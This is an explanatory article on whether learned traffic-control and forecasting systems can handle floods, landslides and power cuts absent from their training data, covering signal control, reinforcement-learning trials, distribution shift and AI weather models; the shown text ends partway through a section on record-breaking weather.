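# Can learned traffic-management systems anticipate floods, outages and landslides they have never observed?

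## How traffic-management systems learn, and what a disaster changes

Traffic management means measuring the traffic on a road network and directing it, mainly by timing signals, setting speed limits and telling drivers which way to go. Cities have used computers for this since the 1960s, and for most of that time the computers followed rules that engineers wrote. A learned traffic-management system does part of this work with a model fitted to recorded or simulated traffic. This can work well because traffic follows regular patterns, so one Tuesday morning looks much like the last. A flood, landslide or power cut disrupts these patterns, and the software then has to produce timings and forecasts for conditions absent from its training data.

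### Detectors, controllers and the control centre

At a junction with traffic lights, detectors count or locate vehicles. Most are wire loops under the road that sense the metal of vehicles above them, though radar units and cameras are increasingly common. The detectors send their readings to the signal controller, the device in a roadside cabinet that switches the lights. The controller works through phases, which are sets of traffic movements that receive green together, such as the northbound and southbound through lanes. The cabinet also holds a conflict monitor, a separate device that shuts down the normal display if two conflicting movements show green at once. Cables or mobile links connect the cabinets to a control centre, where staff watch cameras, log incidents and can override the timings.

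The control centre also tries to reach drivers directly, with less consistent results. Drivers find out about a blocked road from radio bulletins, roadside message signs, apps and websites, and the sight of the queue, according to *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025), which presents a simulator of road incidents called T-REX. Drivers hear at different times and weigh a detour differently, so even a correct message about a detour diverts only some of the traffic.

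### Fixed plans, adaptive control and trained policies

The oldest method is fixed-time control. Engineers choose a cycle length (the time to run through all the phases), a split (each phase's share of the cycle) and an offset (the lag between the greens of neighbouring junctions). The controller repeats this plan, perhaps switching to a different one for the evening peak. Miovision (2026), a company that sells retiming software, says that retiming often happens only every three to five years, at $3,000 to $5,000 per junction. Actuated control also responds to local traffic. The controller extends the green while vehicles keep crossing the detector, up to a maximum, and skips a phase if nobody is waiting for it.

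Adaptive signal control adjusts signal timings to measured traffic, usually across a group of junctions. SCOOT, which British researchers developed in the 1970s, continually adjusts splits, cycle lengths and offsets to balance delays within a region. In SCATS, from Sydney, a regional computer sets targets for cycle length, split and offset, while the controller at each junction extends, shortens or skips phases. Surtrac, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University first installed at nine Pittsburgh junctions in 2012, treats approaching vehicles as jobs to schedule, recomputes the schedule every second, and sends a forecast of outflow to the next junction downstream.

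All three are hand-written optimisers, but they are not necessarily safe in a disaster. An optimiser that releases a platoon of cars generally assumes that the cars can drive away, and Nguyen and colleagues note that adaptive systems "often struggle with large-scale disruptions". Only some of the problems described below are specific to learning; the rest affect automatic control in general.

Learning enters in two places. A learned forecaster takes past and recent traffic and outputs the traffic to expect in ten minutes or tomorrow morning. A learned controller outputs the signal timing itself, and the usual way to train one is reinforcement learning: trial and error, nearly always in a simulator, to maximise a numerical reward. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, give the standard formulation.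 At each step the controller receives a state $s$ (the queue lengths, say), takes an action $a$ (which phase gets green) and collects a reward $r$, such as minus the number of waiting cars. Training searches for a policy, a rule from states to actions, that maximises the expected sum of future rewards

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The average runs over whatever the simulator produced. If the simulator never floods a road, no flood enters the average.

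### What is in service in 2026

Nguyen and colleagues call reinforcement-learning signal control "largely undeployed" in real urban networks. They base this claim on papers from 2022 and 2023, so it needs checking against the field trials.

The largest of these systems controls speed limits rather than traffic lights. Since 8 March 2024, a trained policy has set the limits on 67 gantries along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, trained it in simulation on a seven-mile stretch with eight gantries and one congested on-ramp, then copied the result to every real gantry. Every 30 seconds, each copy takes in speed and occupancy from two nearby radar sensors, plus the limit just set at the next gantry downstream, and outputs a limit between 30 and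 70 mph. Hand-written constraints then correct the output; for instance, the limit may drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy acts without correction up to 98% of the time, excluding gantries with a lower legal maximum. Including those gantries, the figure is 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. They also report a 26% lower crash rate, but this comes from a preliminary comparison with periods when the road had no variable limits, so it doesn't separate the effect of the learned policy from the effect of having variable limits.

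Trials on traffic lights are smaller. A system from the British company VivaCity went live at one junction in Greater Manchester in early 2020 and at three neighbouring junctions in Salford that September (Traffic Technology Today, 2020). The company says the controller uses reinforcement learning (*Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, Highways News). Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local-government programme, reports trials at 15 Manchester junctions over four years and further trials in Cambridge and Peterborough. It concluded that the system handled motor traffic about as well as MOVA, the hand-written control already in place, and that the gains were for pedestrians and cyclists.

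A traffic system described as "deployed" may still depend on human approval, as a Chinese trial shows. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model by reinforcement learning and describe it as managing signals at ten junctions that serve 55,000 drivers a day. They report in the appendix that regulatory and safety constraints made fully automatic control infeasible. For routine traffic, a separate forecaster fitted to the past 30 days predicts the next day's flows, the language model drafts a timing plan from the forecast, and human experts approve the plan before it takes effect. The model adjusts signals in real time only during incidents, under supervision. The system alternated weekly with manual control for six weeks and cut the average queue from 34.5 to 31.3. The measurements cover only weekday evening peaks, excluding holidays, which is sensible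 experimental practice but means the system was tested on the most repetitive traffic.

Several other systems are live under the label of AI, with less said about how anyone trained them:

- At one junction in San Anselmo, California, a controller installed in August 2025 simulates the coming traffic up to ten times a second and picks from a set of allowable plans, according to US DOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026).
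- In Beijing's Haidian district a large model generates about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds and can lengthen a green by 1 to 15 seconds, at 19 junctions, as Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports.
- Across the city in Chaoyang, 62 junctions have run under software agents since June 2026. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) puts the average fall in delay at the main junctions above 15%.
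- In Tees Valley, in northern England, a predictive system covers 196 signal sites. Inc. Russia relays the regional authority's figure of 5,000 hours of delay saved in a year at six junctions.

These are operators' numbers for ordinary traffic. The San Anselmo controller in particular sounds closer to Surtrac than to a trained policy.

A larger group of cities uses learned models only for advice. Google's Green Light infers traffic patterns from Google Maps data and recommends changes to existing plans, which city engineers then apply or ignore. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reports that 18 cities use Green Light, with 114 junctions in Boston. Vancouver began a pilot in July 2026, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*. This advice improves the plan for a typical week, and nobody expects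 it to control traffic during a flood.

Most of the research, including the studies with the largest reported gains, remains in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3% less delay than fixed-time control and 34.4% less than actuated control, at one simulated junction under "nominal operating conditions". *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) finds a gain of 11–32% over well-tuned actuated control but lists several obstacles to field use, including too little testing under varying demand. US DOT's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) reports a gain of up to 19%, also in simulation. The work closest to the subject of disasters, a controller trained to speed a network's recovery after disruption, has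 also been tested only in simulation. AlphaGalileo's *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption* says that the controller would need calibration with local detector and incident data, and validation under real disturbances with human oversight, before field use.

Reinforcement learning is still "largely undeployed" in traffic lights. The signal trials known to use it cover a few dozen junctions in total, while SCATS alone runs more than 63,000.

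### One queue, two meanings

Taschin and colleagues name distribution shift as a main obstacle to adoption. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. If $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the outcome of interest, this means $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)\neq P_{\text{use}}(X,Y)$. Conditions are out-of-distribution when the training data contain few or no examples of them.

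Suppose the eastbound detector at a junction registers a queue of twelve cars in one lane. On a normal day, roughly one car leaves every two seconds on green, so 25 seconds of green clears the queue.

If a stadium empties nearby, the queue might reach sixty cars when the training data never went past twenty-five. The input is new, but the cars still leave at one every two seconds, and a long green is still right. This is covariate shift, in which $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. The model has to extrapolate and may do it badly. In principle, more training data from the missing range is enough to fix this (Taschin et al.).

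Now suppose the queue is twelve again, but the road beyond the junction is under water. The detector gives the same reading as on the normal day, but a green light lets almost no cars through, or lets them into the middle of the junction, where they block the cross street. The same input now leads to a different outcome, so $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed. This is concept shift. For a signal controller, Taschin and colleagues describe it as a change in the transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance of each next state given the present state and action. When that changes, the values that the policy learned for its actions go out of date.

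More training data may not help much here, because the model's input does not distinguish a flood from a normal day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving eastbound traffic the green scores 10 points on a normal day and loses 100 when the road beyond has flooded, while holding it on red scores zero. If one in a thousand of the training examples with a queue of twelve comes from a flood, the green scores 9.89 on average, so the trained policy will choose green for that queue every time, even in a flood. Red would score better only if floods supplied more than one in eleven of those examples.

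A better input can distinguish them. A detector on the far side of the junction would show that nothing is moving there, and a policy with some memory could take into account that the last green released no cars. But the combination of a queue at the junction, a standstill beyond it and no discharge on green is then a distinct input. If training contained few examples of it, the controller faces the other problem and has to extrapolate.

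Distribution shift doesn't always make a controller fail. Every controller trained in a simulator encounters some when it is deployed on real roads. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the mismatch between simulated and real data for Interstate 24 and found that their policy tolerated it. Whether a policy fails depends on how large the shift is and whether it changes the relationship the policy relies on.

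### What a flood, a landslide and a blackout each take away

A flood closes roads gradually across an area. Low underpasses flood first, then the streets around them, and shallow water slows traffic on a road well before anyone closes it. The usable network therefore changes from hour to hour, and a forecast that was right about the first closures may soon be wrong. Demand changes at the same time, since some people stay at home and others leave work early. When the water drains, the roads reopen in a different order from the one in which they closed.

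A landslide suddenly removes one link from the road network, while detectors, signals and roads elsewhere keep working. For the first few minutes the readings probably look like those after a serious crash, with a queue on one side and an empty road on the other, so a system trained on crashes may respond reasonably at first. But a crash clears in an hour or two, while a buried road can stay shut for weeks, often in hilly country where the only detour is long and was not built for the extra traffic. A model that has learned to predict recovery by the evening will keep predicting it even though the road is still shut.

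A power cut leaves every road open but disables the lights, sensors and communications together. The learned system therefore loses its inputs and its means of acting at the same moment, even if the computer that runs it is in a data centre with its own supply. Cities plan for single failures. A SCATS junction that loses its link to the regional computer continues under local control, and the Interstate 24 software fills in missing sensor values by interpolation before the policy uses them. Both measures depend on something nearby still having power. Interpolating across one dead radar unit is harmless, but it is impossible when a whole district loses power because no nearby readings remain. The worst case is software that records missing data as a count of zero and so treats a jammed street as empty.

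### Four separate achievements

City announcements rarely specify which part of a disaster the software is meant to handle. ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) describes a predictive system that the Cyberabad Police were considering with the Swiss startup Transcality for Hyderabad's technology corridor. It would combine a virtual model of the roads, historical congestion data, live cameras and Google location data to forecast jams and retime signals automatically. It would "also help in managing emergencies" by predicting how congestion from a road accident spreads to nearby streets and alerting traffic staff. In February 2026 the police commissioner was still examining whether the plan was feasible. In Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026), Dubai's transport authority similarly promises signals that anticipate bottlenecks and help reduce congestion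 by at least 10%.

"Handling a disaster" can mean any of four things:

1. Foreseeing the event, which takes a hazard forecast: a prediction that this underpass will flood tonight or that this slope will fail.
2. Predicting its effect on traffic, which means working out where the vehicles will go, and where they will queue, once particular roads or signals are out.
3. Responding well once it has begun, with timings, speed limits and diversions that leave people better off than the existing plan would have.
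4. Failing safely, which means that when the learned part is wrong or has no data, the system drops to a fallback, a simpler mode such as fixed timing, flashing lights or human command, before anyone comes to harm.

Each can occur without the others. The Hyderabad proposal claims to predict traffic effects and to respond, both after an accident has happened. It does not claim to predict floods, and forecasting congestion "before traffic piles up" is a different skill from forecasting a flood. An old fixed-time junction can't predict or respond to anything, yet it may fail more safely than one controlled by a learned system.

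The best field evidence that a learned policy can respond to events without anticipating them comes from Interstate 24, where one was used to set speed limits. Zhang and colleagues labelled 546 episodes of congestion outside the daily pattern in the first half of 2024, many probably caused by crashes. On average, the policy reacted less than a minute after the congestion began, while the control centre's records, where they existed, began more than nine minutes after it. For the first two months, the policy ran on live data but did not control the signs. It could react quickly because slow traffic ahead calls for a lower limit whatever the cause, so the relation it had learned still held. Its constraints keep the posted limits lawful, consistent from sign to sign and close to the actual speed of traffic, but none of them checks whether road conditions resemble anything in the simulator where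 the policy trained.

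## What past traffic can reveal about a coming disaster

The speed-limit policy on Interstate 24 reacted to congestion that had already formed. Foreseeing a disaster from traffic data is harder, because the traffic would have to change before the water rises or the slope fails. It probably won't in most cases, because traffic rarely helps cause these events. Rain forms in the atmosphere, slopes fail when water builds up in the soil, and grid faults start in power lines and substations. A lorry that brings down a power line is a rare exception. Three hours before a landslide, the traffic probably looks much as it does on any other wet afternoon, so software that receives only traffic data has little to distinguish the two.

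### The information argument

A forecast can draw only on what is in its input. Clever processing may bring out a pattern that a person would miss, but it can't put one there. Information theory makes this exact. Let $D$ stand for whether a disaster starts at some place in the next six hours, and $T$ for all the traffic on record up to now, including the archive that trained the model. The mutual information between them is

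$$I(D;T)=H(D)-H(D\mid T),$$

where $H(D)$ measures the uncertainty about $D$ before anyone looks at the traffic, and $H(D\mid T)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If traffic and disasters are independent, the mutual information is zero. The model computes its forecast $F$ from $T$ alone, so the data-processing inequality applies:

$$I(D;F)\le I(D;T).$$

A larger network or a better training method may help a system extract more of the information that past traffic contains about a coming disaster, but it can't extract more than is there. Adding a rain gauge to the input can raise that limit by providing information that the traffic data lacks.

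The inequality doesn't determine how large $I(D;T)$ is, but it isn't exactly zero. Traffic records carry dates, so a model could learn that floods come in the rainy season, which people already know. Taschin and colleagues similarly note that a system can predict changes in ordinary traffic arrivals that follow the hour and the day of the week, but that many other changes have causes it can't observe.

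The same inequality limits what traffic can add to other data. Suppose traffic and the disaster are connected only through $W$, meaning the weather, the state of the ground and the grid, and the public warnings so far. Then $I(D;T)\le I(D;W)$, so anyone who observed $W$ directly could predict the disaster at least as well as someone who observed only traffic. In practice nobody observes all of $W$. Rain gauges are sparse, and drivers use streets that have none, so traffic might still reveal something a city's instruments have missed.

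### Where traffic does change early

Traffic can slow before a flood because drivers slow down in heavy rain, which falls before an underpass fills. But traffic speed is a poor measure of rainfall. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Road Weather Management Program*, average freeway speeds fall by 3–13% in light rain or snow, by 3–16% in heavy rain, and by 10–12% in low visibility, so a 10% slowdown could mean any of these conditions. Speeds fall more on city streets, by 10–25% on wet pavement, but streets are often wet without flooding.

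Suppose, with invented numbers, that floods occur on one day in a thousand, and that traffic slows noticeably before every flood but slows just as much on 5% of other days. About one slow day in 51 then ends in a flood, which is nearly twenty times the base rate, so traffic does carry information about floods. But a control centre that closed an underpass on every slow day would be wrong about fifty times for each time it was right, and a rain radar would give it the same information more directly.

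Evacuations are a better objection, because they can start days before a disaster. Hurricane Irma reached the Florida Keys at about 9 am on 10 September 2017. *Time To Leave*, by Marasco, Murray-Tuite and colleagues, cites detector counts that put the start of the Keys evacuation 120 hours before landfall and its peak about 89 hours before. It also finds that most of Florida's evacuation traffic left before the start times local authorities had recommended. A system using only traffic data could in principle have detected the evacuation before most of those start times.

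But the drivers were acting on a forecast. *Hurricane Irma Evacuees Use Florida 511* reports that the governor declared a state of emergency on 4 September, six days before landfall. The weather service posted a first watch notice the same day. The traffic started on 5 September, five days before the disaster but a day after public warnings had identified the threat. Marasco and colleagues note similar peaks the day after the hurricane watches for Rita and Ike.

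The travel times for Irma were also hard to interpret. Marasco and colleagues found long travel times from Key Largo to Belle Glade, a main route out of the Keys, on the afternoon of the evacuation peak, but times were equally long in weeks without a hurricane. From the evening of 9 September to the evening of the 12th, Google Maps estimates stayed slightly high, although counts from a road detector near Key Largo were below 100 vehicles for most of that time. The researchers suspect that Google was mostly filling in historical values, unless debris had slowed the few cars left. A learned system that uses such a feed may receive data showing a normal week's traffic during the storm.

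In New York, taxi travel times became unusual about a day before two hurricanes arrived. Donovan and Work (2015), in *Using coarse GPS data to quantify city-scale transportation system resilience*, analyzed nearly 700 million taxi trips over four years. They divided the city into four zones and computed the average travel time per mile between every pair of zones for each hour. They then compared each hour with the same hour in other weeks and flagged the most unusual 5%. Hurricane Sandy produced the longest anomaly, 132 hours, which began at 9 pm on 28 October 2012, roughly a day before the storm came ashore. The anomaly for Hurricane Irene began at 1 pm on 27 August 2011, also the day before the storm arrived.

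The taxi anomalies that gave a day's warning are hard to read as independent evidence of a storm, because they began around the time that public transport shut down. *Transportation During and After Hurricane Sandy* (Kaufman, Qing and colleagues, 2012) records that the subway began shutting down at 7 pm on 28 October and that the buses stopped at 9 pm, the same hour in which the taxi anomaly began. For Irene, the last trains left at noon, an hour before the taxis became unusual, according to WNYC's *NY Subway System Shuts Down Due to Hurricane Irene*. This timing doesn't prove that the shutdowns caused the anomalies, but the officials who ordered the shutdowns were already following the forecast. For Sandy, the mayor had activated the coastal storm plan two days earlier.

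This precursor also depends on policy. Irene was the first storm for which New York closed its subway in advance, so a model trained on data from before August 2011 would have had no example of the pattern. Kaufman and colleagues describe a cloudburst in August 2007 that dropped about 3.5 inches of rain, overwhelmed the pumps and stopped trains in the morning rush hour. The subway had not been closed beforehand, so taxi data could not have shown a closure before the storm.

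An anomaly in traffic data also doesn't show what caused it. Of the ten longest anomalies that Donovan and Work found, five were due to blizzards, one to New Year's Eve, and two had no known cause. During most of the Sandy anomaly, taxis moved faster than usual because the storm had emptied the streets. The worst delays came almost two days after landfall, when people returned to the city while much of the transit system was still shut. A system that looked only for jams would have issued its strongest alert then. Donovan and Work's definition of a normal hour also included data from the weeks after each event, which a live system wouldn't have.

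Drivers can also report water on the road through apps such as Waze. These reports come closest to revealing something that no instrument has measured. The clearest lead times, however, are for other incidents. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Considerations of Current and Emerging Transportation Management Center Data* summarises a comparison by the I-95 Corridor Coalition in which Waze users reported crashes 3 minutes before the road agencies did, and disabled vehicles 14 to 16 minutes before. The agencies' logs contained only 4% to 40% of the Waze events, depending on the type. The rest may include both incidents that the agencies missed and mistaken reports.

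All of these reports came after the event, so this is early detection rather than foresight. Similar figures for floods are hard to get because road agencies keep few records of flooded streets. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Crowdsourced Flood Incident Reports Using Waze Data* (Praharaj, Zahura and colleagues, 2021) examines whether Waze reports from Norfolk, Virginia, were reliable enough to fill that gap. If low underpasses flood first, a report from one of them can still give some warning for the streets around it. A sudden grid fault has no such sequence, and there is usually no public warning that drivers could act on beforehand.

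### Ten years of data and a hundred-year flood

A city can get around the information limit by adding rainfall, river levels and official warnings to the model's input. But the model then needs examples of these inputs from before and during a disaster, and the record may contain none.

The return period of a flood is the average time between floods of at least that size at one place. A 1-in-100-year flood therefore has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. If the years are independent and the climate is steady, the chance that a ten-year record at one site contains at least one is

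$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 0.096,$$

or about 9.6%. More than nine such records in ten have no flood of this size in them. An even chance of catching one takes 69 years of data, and a 95% chance takes about 300. Many traffic models use far less than ten years. The forecaster in the Chinese trial by Zou and colleagues was fitted to the past 30 days, and 30 days have about a 1-in-1,200 chance of containing a hundred-year flood, ignoring the seasons.

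### Why reweighting doesn't help

The usual statistical remedy for covariate shift is to make the old data resemble the new by giving some examples more weight. If heavy rain fell on 1% of the recorded days but will fall on 5% of days next winter, each recorded day of heavy rain counts five times. In general, an example with input $x$ gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

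and the average error under the new conditions equals the weighted average under the old ones, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(X)\,\ell]$, where $\ell$ is the error on one example.

This weighting works only if the old data cover everything that can occur under the new conditions. If the record contains no cloudburst strong enough to flood an underpass, but planners expect one on 2% of days, its weight is $0.02/0$, which is undefined. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states the condition formally: for some $\epsilon>0$, $p_{\text{old}}(x)\ge\epsilon$ at every $x$ that can occur under the new conditions. When $\epsilon$ is small, the estimates become unstable, and when no such $\epsilon$ exists, the method is "inapplicable without modification".

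The software may not give an error message when the record contains no flood days. It computes a weighted sum over the recorded days, so floods add nothing to the total. Suppose floods occur on 2% of days, and the model's travel-time forecast is off by 2 minutes on ordinary days and 60 minutes on flood days. The true average error is $0.98\times 2+0.02\times 60=3.16$ minutes, but the weighted sum omits the flood term and gives only 1.96 minutes.

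A single recorded flood makes the ratio finite but unreliable. In a record of 3,650 days, one flood day would get a weight of 73, and everything the model learned about floods would come from that one storm. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the existing theory avoids this situation by assuming that the ratio has an upper bound or that the analyst knows it exactly. The paper develops a way to estimate ratios with no upper bound, which could help with conditions that are extremely rare in the old data. It can't help with conditions that are absent, because the ratio doesn't exist for them.

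Analysts rarely know either probability, so they estimate the ratio from samples. *Mandoline* (2021) describes one approach, which is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and turn its output into weights. As *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) sets out, the standard setting therefore includes a sample of the new inputs as well as the old data. A city doesn't have that sample for a flood that hasn't happened yet. It would have to take one from a simulator or from another city, and the accuracy of the weights would then depend on how realistic the simulator is or how closely the two cities resemble each other.

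### What makes extrapolation possible anyway

*Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* observes that past data generally can't reveal anything about new conditions if the two have nothing in common and there is no prior knowledge of a link between them. Traffic in a flood is rarely that different from past traffic. A system can extrapolate from recorded cases to missing ones when some assumption connects them, and how well it does so depends on whether that assumption holds in the disaster.

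The mildest assumption is smoothness, meaning a small change in the input causes only a small change in the outcome. A model relies on this when it extends a curve beyond the data. The assumption is reasonable for somewhat heavier rain but riskier for deep water. Suppose cars average 50 km/h on a dry road, 45 km/h in 5 cm of water and 40 km/h in 10 cm. A straight line through these points predicts 20 km/h in 30 cm of water, a depth at which many cars would stall. Traffic slows gradually up to some depth and then stops, and a record of shallow puddles doesn't show where that depth is.

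Physical laws extrapolate better because they don't depend on past traffic data. Even in a flood, cars that enter a road either leave it or remain on it. If 600 cars an hour arrive at a blocked single-lane road and none turns back, 300 cars will be queued after half an hour, filling 2.1 km at 7 metres per car. This calculation requires no flood data. But someone has to enter the blockage into the model, and physical laws don't determine how many drivers will turn back.

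A city can use data from similar places for that part. This assumes that drivers elsewhere respond in the same way once the model accounts for relevant differences, such as water depth, number of lanes and detour length. How much this helps depends on what people mean by a "never observed" event.

### Three meanings of "never observed"

An event may be new only to one site, as when an underpass floods for the first time in a city where other underpasses have flooded before. This is the most favourable case for learning, since the other sites have the same drivers, the same kind of detectors and much the same signal rules. The model has to describe sites by their features, though, because a model that identifies each site only by name cannot apply what it learned from floods elsewhere. Pooling the sites also enlarges the record. A hundred underpasses over ten years make 1,000 site-years, in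 which one would expect ten hundred-year floods. If the sites were independent, the record would almost certainly contain at least one. But neighbouring underpasses flood in the same storms. If they always flooded together, the chance of the record containing any such flood would be only 9.6%, and the ten expected floods would be an average over many records with none and a few with a hundred.

An event may also be new to the city but on record elsewhere. Data from distant cities are useful because their storms are closer to independent. The physics of water and queues should transfer well between cities, but it is less certain that people's behaviour will. When Hurricane Georges threatened the Florida Keys in 1998, only about 53% of residents left despite a mandatory order, according to earlier research reviewed by Marasco and colleagues. The Keys also have only one evacuation route. In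 New York, the gridlock after Sandy had much to do with the closure of the subway, which most cities don't have. A model trained on New York's recovery might predict a similar jam in a city where hardly anyone takes the train, and one trained on that city would probably fail to predict New York's.

Finally, an event may appear in no record anywhere. Engineers then have no examples to transfer and must rely on physics, simulation and limits they set by hand. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar difference in a weather model. It could still forecast strong cyclones, though less well, when they removed such storms in one ocean basin from its training data, but it failed when they removed them worldwide. Traffic models may not transfer even that well between cities.

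Many events that have never been recorded are combinations of familiar ones. For example, a landslide might cut a road and a power line while the valley below is flooding. There may be no record of a landslide, an outage and a flood happening together, even though each has been recorded separately. A model could then use physics to predict how the queue grows, and data from past blackouts to predict how drivers behave at unlit signals. It would still have no data on how the parts interact, such as whether drivers who meet a dark junction turn back towards the flooded road.

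## Forecasting floods, landslides and outages beyond the record

Traffic data give little advance warning of a disaster, so a city that wants warning has to get it from weather models, river gauges, slope sensors and the power company. These sources don't describe roads, so a flood forecast has to convert rainfall to runoff, runoff to water depth, and depth to whether a vehicle can still get through. Errors at each step carry over to the next and can grow.

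### From rainfall to one underpass

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two hectares of streets and roofs drain towards an underpass. The inflow is

$$Q=C\,i\,A,$$

where $C$ is the fraction of rain that runs off, $i$ is the rainfall intensity and $A$ is the area. If 90% runs off, rain at 60 mm an hour brings in $0.9\times0.06\times20{,}000=1{,}080$ cubic metres an hour. Pumps remove 720 of these. The remaining 360 collect on a low stretch of 600 square metres, so the water rises by 60 cm an hour and reaches 30 cm, where many cars would stall, after half an hour.

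If the rain is 20% heavier than forecast, the water rises 60% faster and reaches 30 cm in 19 minutes. If the rain falls at 40 mm an hour, the pumps just keep up and the underpass stays dry. If leaves block the pump inlet during the original storm, which no weather forecast would show, drivers have ten minutes before the water reaches 30 cm.

This calculation works for storms that the underpass has never had, because it only keeps account of water. A street network is harder, since water runs from one street into the next. Engineers divide a terrain map into cells and compute the flow between them, subject to

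$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial t}+\frac{\partial (hu)}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial (hv)}{\partial y}=r-d,$$

where $h$ is the depth, $u$ and $v$ are the water's velocities, $r$ is the rate of rain and $d$ is the rate at which drains remove water. A second set of equations gives the velocities from slope, depth and friction. A grid fine enough to separate the carriageway from the kerb may take too long to run during a storm.

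Engineers run a flood simulator in advance on hundreds of storms, including some larger than any on record, and train a fast surrogate model to reproduce the depths it computes. The surrogate doesn't have to extrapolate to a hundred-year storm if its training data already include several. Training on simulations avoids the shortage of flooded-street records, but the surrogate also copies the simulator's mistakes. If the terrain map lacks a culvert, both models will predict flooding in the wrong street.

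Predicting whether a riverside road will flood requires only the river level and the height of the road surface. If the road lies 4.2 m above the gauge's zero and the forecast peak is 4.5 m with a typical error of 0.4 m, the chance of some water on the road is about 77% and the chance of more than 30 cm is 50%. A road operator needs these probabilities for each stretch of road and each hour before deciding whether to close it. The operator needs them for different depths because a fire engine can get through water that would stop a car.

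### A weather model trained without strong hurricanes

The rainfall forecasts at the start of this chain increasingly come from AI weather models. A physics-based weather model computes the next state of the atmosphere from equations for how air and heat move. An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the present state, outputs the state some hours later, and repeats the step on its own output. It is usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. A purely learned network contains no physical equations, so it is unclear whether it can forecast a storm stronger than any in ERA5.

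Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to retrain. They used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. From one training set they removed every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all hurricanes and typhoons above Category 2. For a control set, they removed as many samples at random but kept the strong storms. Two more sets lacked strong storms only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the full data, for a total of 25.

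The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, meaning that their central pressure in ERA5 was below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Every network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, so each version produced 5,100 forecasts from a given stage of the storms' growth.

The full and control versions followed the strengthening fairly well, though both forecast a storm that was somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms had some skill for the first day, but the strengthening it forecast slowed sharply as the real pressure approached 988 hPa, and its forecast pressure barely fell below 980. When the researchers started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training, it forecast that the storm would weaken. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions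 predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late, while every forecast from the version trained without strong storms kept it above 980.

That version was as accurate as the others on ordinary global weather and weak tropical storms, so the usual benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the problem. Its output also gave no indication that the forecast for Lee was wrong.

The training data included mid-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help. Mid-latitude storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical storms get theirs from the heat released by condensing water, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. Networks trained without one basin's strong storms still forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm tested there, often to well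 below 970 hPa. In the Western Pacific, their forecasts were similar to those of networks trained on all the data for 3 of 13 storms. Sun and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come from having fewer strong storms to learn from, since the Western Pacific supplied about 51% of those removed worldwide.

The experiment covers one model and one hazard. Sun and colleagues conjecture that the failure extends to other AI weather models, which learn in much the same way. They also doubt that adding physical constraints would be enough to fix it. The full version forecast strong storms far better than the version trained without them, even though its forecasts violated the balance between wind and pressure near the storm centre about as badly.

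They consider adding synthetic storms from physics-based models to the training data more promising. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, show how to make storms that nobody has observed. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Hakim and Agrawal used gradient descent through a weather model to find small changes in its starting conditions that would turn it towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They found similar solutions for four other hurricanes. If the model that generates such a storm has learned only from weaker ones, the storm may be wrong in the same way.

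### Record-breaking weather, misses and false alarms

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Interstate 24 researchers) tested existing AI models on weather records set after the models' training period. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the single high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They defined a record as any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same grid cell and calendar month. In 2020 they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land.

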